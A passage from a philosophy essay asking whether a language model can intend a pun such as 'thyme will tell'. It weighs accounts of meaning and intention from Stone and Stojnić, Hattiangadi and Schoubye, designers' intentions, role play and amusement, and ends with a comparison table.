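Puns fit the first premise well. The joke about the cartographer's marriage depends on both meanings of "projection." If only an intention can select a meaning, a human comedian selects both and a language model selects neither. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs from a model's output, so they can say the joke seems to work because the reader supplies both meanings, as she would if the wind had written it in the sand.

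Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that their words are therefore meaningless. They point to human errors. Someone in a quiz who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. The answer is false and loses the point, but it still has a meaning. So a word can have its ordinary meaning without any intention to use it.

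On Stone and Stojnić's account, which word someone produces depends on the item their brain's language system selected, and the word's meaning comes from its conventions and history. This also explains Sita's case, since she selected the word for the animal, so her example doesn't favour either theory. The slip about rats, however, favours Stone and Stojnić. They argue that language models select words in a comparable way. In training, a network learns to represent "racket" differently near "tennis" than near "din", and these representations affect what it writes next.

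Stone and Stojnić apply their theory to Marion Starlight as well. Suppose a human friend plays the same game, means to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and gets the facts wrong. Stone and Stojnić think the text is still about Robespierre. This shows that a new name can refer to someone other than the person its user had in mind, but the friend did intend to introduce a name. The example is much weaker evidence that someone could introduce a name without any intention.

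Stone and Stojnić's account gives the model's "thyme" its ordinary meaning, the herb, but the pun also needs "time", a different word that the model didn't write. So the conventions of English can't by themselves make the sentence a joke about time. Somebody has to connect the two words, and that could be the model or just the reader. Stone and Stojnić leave this open, explicitly separating whether a chatbot's sentence has a meaning from whether the chatbot meant anything by it.

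Their description of slips also suggests how the pun could be both meaningful and accidental. When people look for a word, related words become active too, and sometimes they say the wrong one. Ten turns about herbs could make "thyme" so active that it replaces "time", much as "rats" replaced "cats" in the quiz.

They give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Post-training rewards texts that people rate highly, which may have little to do with getting a particular idea across. It reflects the average preferences of paid raters, not the current user's state of mind. A chatbot could also choose the most highly rated text at each point without committing to any outcome. Williams raises a similar doubt.

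These arguments rest on how developers train models, but a trained network may contain more than its training objective suggests. Kwon studied what models represent about their users, and Shkolnikov studied whether models keep to a choice. Neither study establishes a communicative intention in Grice's sense, but both show that such questions can be tested by experiment.

### The developers' intentions

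When a bank's computer sends an email that begins "Message for Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer, although no employee was thinking of him. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* uses this example to argue that the people who design a system can give its words meaning. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees states a truth because its makers designed it to. The essay argues that developers likewise designed ChatGPT to produce true and relevant sentences, and that they succeeded. It relies partly on ChatGPT's explanations of how it works, which are weak support even though the essay treats them as summaries of published information, not as introspection.

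The makers of a thermostat decide in advance what any number on the display will stand for, and this covers even a reading that nobody has thought about. Developers can't cover an unforeseen joke in the same way. They may well want their model to be funny, and some train it to be, but they have no rule that connects words to jokes as a thermostat's display connects numbers to temperatures. Stone and Stojnić make the same objection about meaning in general. No designer decided what ChatGPT should express in a given reply or which words would express it.

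In Anscombe's terms, the developers' act may be intentional under the description "building a model that makes jokes" but not under "making a pun about this user's thyme". Similarly, a parent who teaches a child to pun wants the child to make puns, but the child's first new pun is either intended by the child or an accident.

Developers can also train a habit into a model without meaning to, as OpenAI did with its models' goblin metaphors. A user might have taken one of these metaphors for a joke, but nobody at OpenAI had intended it as one.

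Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build identical models, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other to chat. If the designers' purposes gave the words their meaning, the same joke would be meaningful from the second model and meaningless from the first, which they find odd.

A purpose could also come from training without anyone foreseeing the result. Millière and Buckner explain that, on many theories, an internal state can get a function from a history of selection, including a network's training. If training strengthened a state because it produced puns that raters enjoyed, producing puns may be its function, even when the pun is about a herb that no rater had read about. But something can have a function without intending anything, as bright petals have the function of attracting bees though the flower has no intention to attract them. So the history of training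 could explain why "thyme will tell" counts as a joke without settling whether anyone made it on purpose.

### A witty character

Shanahan and colleagues suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, the Assistant is fond of puns the way Hamlet is fond of his father. Both claims are true within the fiction, and no real person has to feel the fondness.

However, a joke made by a fictional character is still a real joke. A novelist can tell us that her hero writes magnificent poems without composing any, but if she wants to show him making a good pun, she has to think of it herself. Similarly, even if the Assistant is fictional, something real had to produce "thyme will tell".

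In fiction, we look to the author for the real intention. Mrs Malaprop, in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, says that someone is "as headstrong as an allegory on the banks of the Nile". She means "alligator", so Sheridan intends the joke and she doesn't. When a language model plays a character, the network takes the author's place, and whether it has an author's intentions is still the question we started with. We shouldn't answer it by quoting the character.

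This warning matters most when the user asks about the joke. A novelist can decide in chapter ten that her hero's remark in chapter one was a trap, and it then becomes true in the story that he planned it from the start, even if she hadn't. If the Assistant answers, "I was wondering when you would notice," that could be true of the Assistant in the same way, though the network may have represented no joke when it wrote the first reply.

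A defender of the model's intentions can answer that the comparison with fiction fails because Hamlet can't reply to the audience, whereas the Assistant answers this user, advises her on slugs and can drop a joke that upsets her. If the network reliably produces behaviour that adapts in this way, an interpretationist will say that the character's intentions are as real as any others. Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of a separate agent for each conversation is close to this view. The same experiments would show how far the agent's jokes adapt to the user, whether we call it a character or a mind.

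### Joking without being amused

Someone might object that a language model can't joke on purpose if it enjoys nothing, because it then can't find anything funny. On this view, making a joke means aiming at something funny, which requires a sense of what is funny. Having that sense means being amused by things, and amusement involves enjoyment, as in Clark's account.

A person can recognise what is funny without being amused by it. A comedian who tells a joke for the two hundredth time may be bored by it, but she still pauses where it gets a laugh. A father can find knock-knock jokes painful and still write them for a six-year-old. Both intend their jokes, because they choose the words for their effect on somebody else.

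The objector can answer that the comedian used to find the joke funny and the father once laughed at similar ones, so their own past amusement taught them what works. But people can learn what pleases others in other ways. A colour-blind decorator can learn which paints customers like together from what they buy and return. He misses part of what the customers enjoy and will probably make odd mistakes, but he still chooses the colours on purpose. A language model could likewise learn from human text and ratings which remarks make people laugh.

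Whether models learn this well enough is an empirical question, and their record with fake puns gives some reason for doubt. But a model that can't tell the pun "thyme will tell" from the fake "sage will tell" lacks a skill, and experiments can test for that skill without measuring enjoyment.

Amusement might still matter indirectly. Some philosophers tie desire to the capacity for pleasure, and Cappelen and Dever discuss the objection that ChatGPT has no desires because it feels nothing. If that theory of desire were right, a model without feelings couldn't want the user to laugh. Davidson's theory requires less, since a pro-attitude needn't involve pleasure, just as people book dental appointments without expecting to enjoy them. An interpretationist wouldn't require feelings either. So someone can consistently hold that the model intended "thyme will tell" and that it had no experience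 of making the joke.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

The table applies each view to "thyme will tell", still supposing that the experiments came out in favour of a joke.

| View | Whose intention was the pun? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | The model's | A simple habit predicts its jokes just as well |
| Representationalism | The model's, if an internal state guided the choice | The state causes the word even where the pun can't work |
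| Cappelen and Dever | The model's | The line turns out to be an accident |
| Library view | Nobody's, or that of whoever first made the pun | Jokes whose meaning human text can't supply |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nobody's | A good argument that models can intend to refer to things |
| Stone and Stojnić | Probably nobody's, though the words have meaning | Evidence that the model commits to a joke for this reader |
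| Designers' intentions | The developers', but only in a general way | Evidence that they wanted this kind of pun |
| Role play | The character's, within the fiction | Evidence that the network has an author's intentions |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Goldstein and Levinstein don't know whether a model's goals survive changes of wording. An experimenter could find out by asking the user's last question in fifty different ways. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots aim at the current user's state of mind. They would have less reason to doubt this if the model reliably tailored its jokes to what this user knew, and did so because of an internal representation of her. Whether the model recalled a joke is also a factual question, and the answer affects nearly every row of the table.

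Other disagreements would remain after any experiment. Suppose the model's puns adapt to the user, persist when she rewords her question, and depend on a state that guides the choice of words. A representationalist would call that state an intention. A defender of the library view could describe it as the means by which the model passes on human joking. If both expect the same behavior from the model, they disagree only about the word "intention". Much the same is true of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that the output is meaningless. They can predict, just as Stone and Stojnić can, that the user will understand the sentence and laugh.

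The dispute over commitment is partly about what "intention" means. Researchers can measure how firmly a model holds on to a planned joke, but theories differ on how firmly it must hold on for the state to count as an intention. Bratman's theory is stricter than an interpretationist's. The difference matters mainly for jokes planned several turns ahead, since a spontaneous pun needs no earlier commitment.
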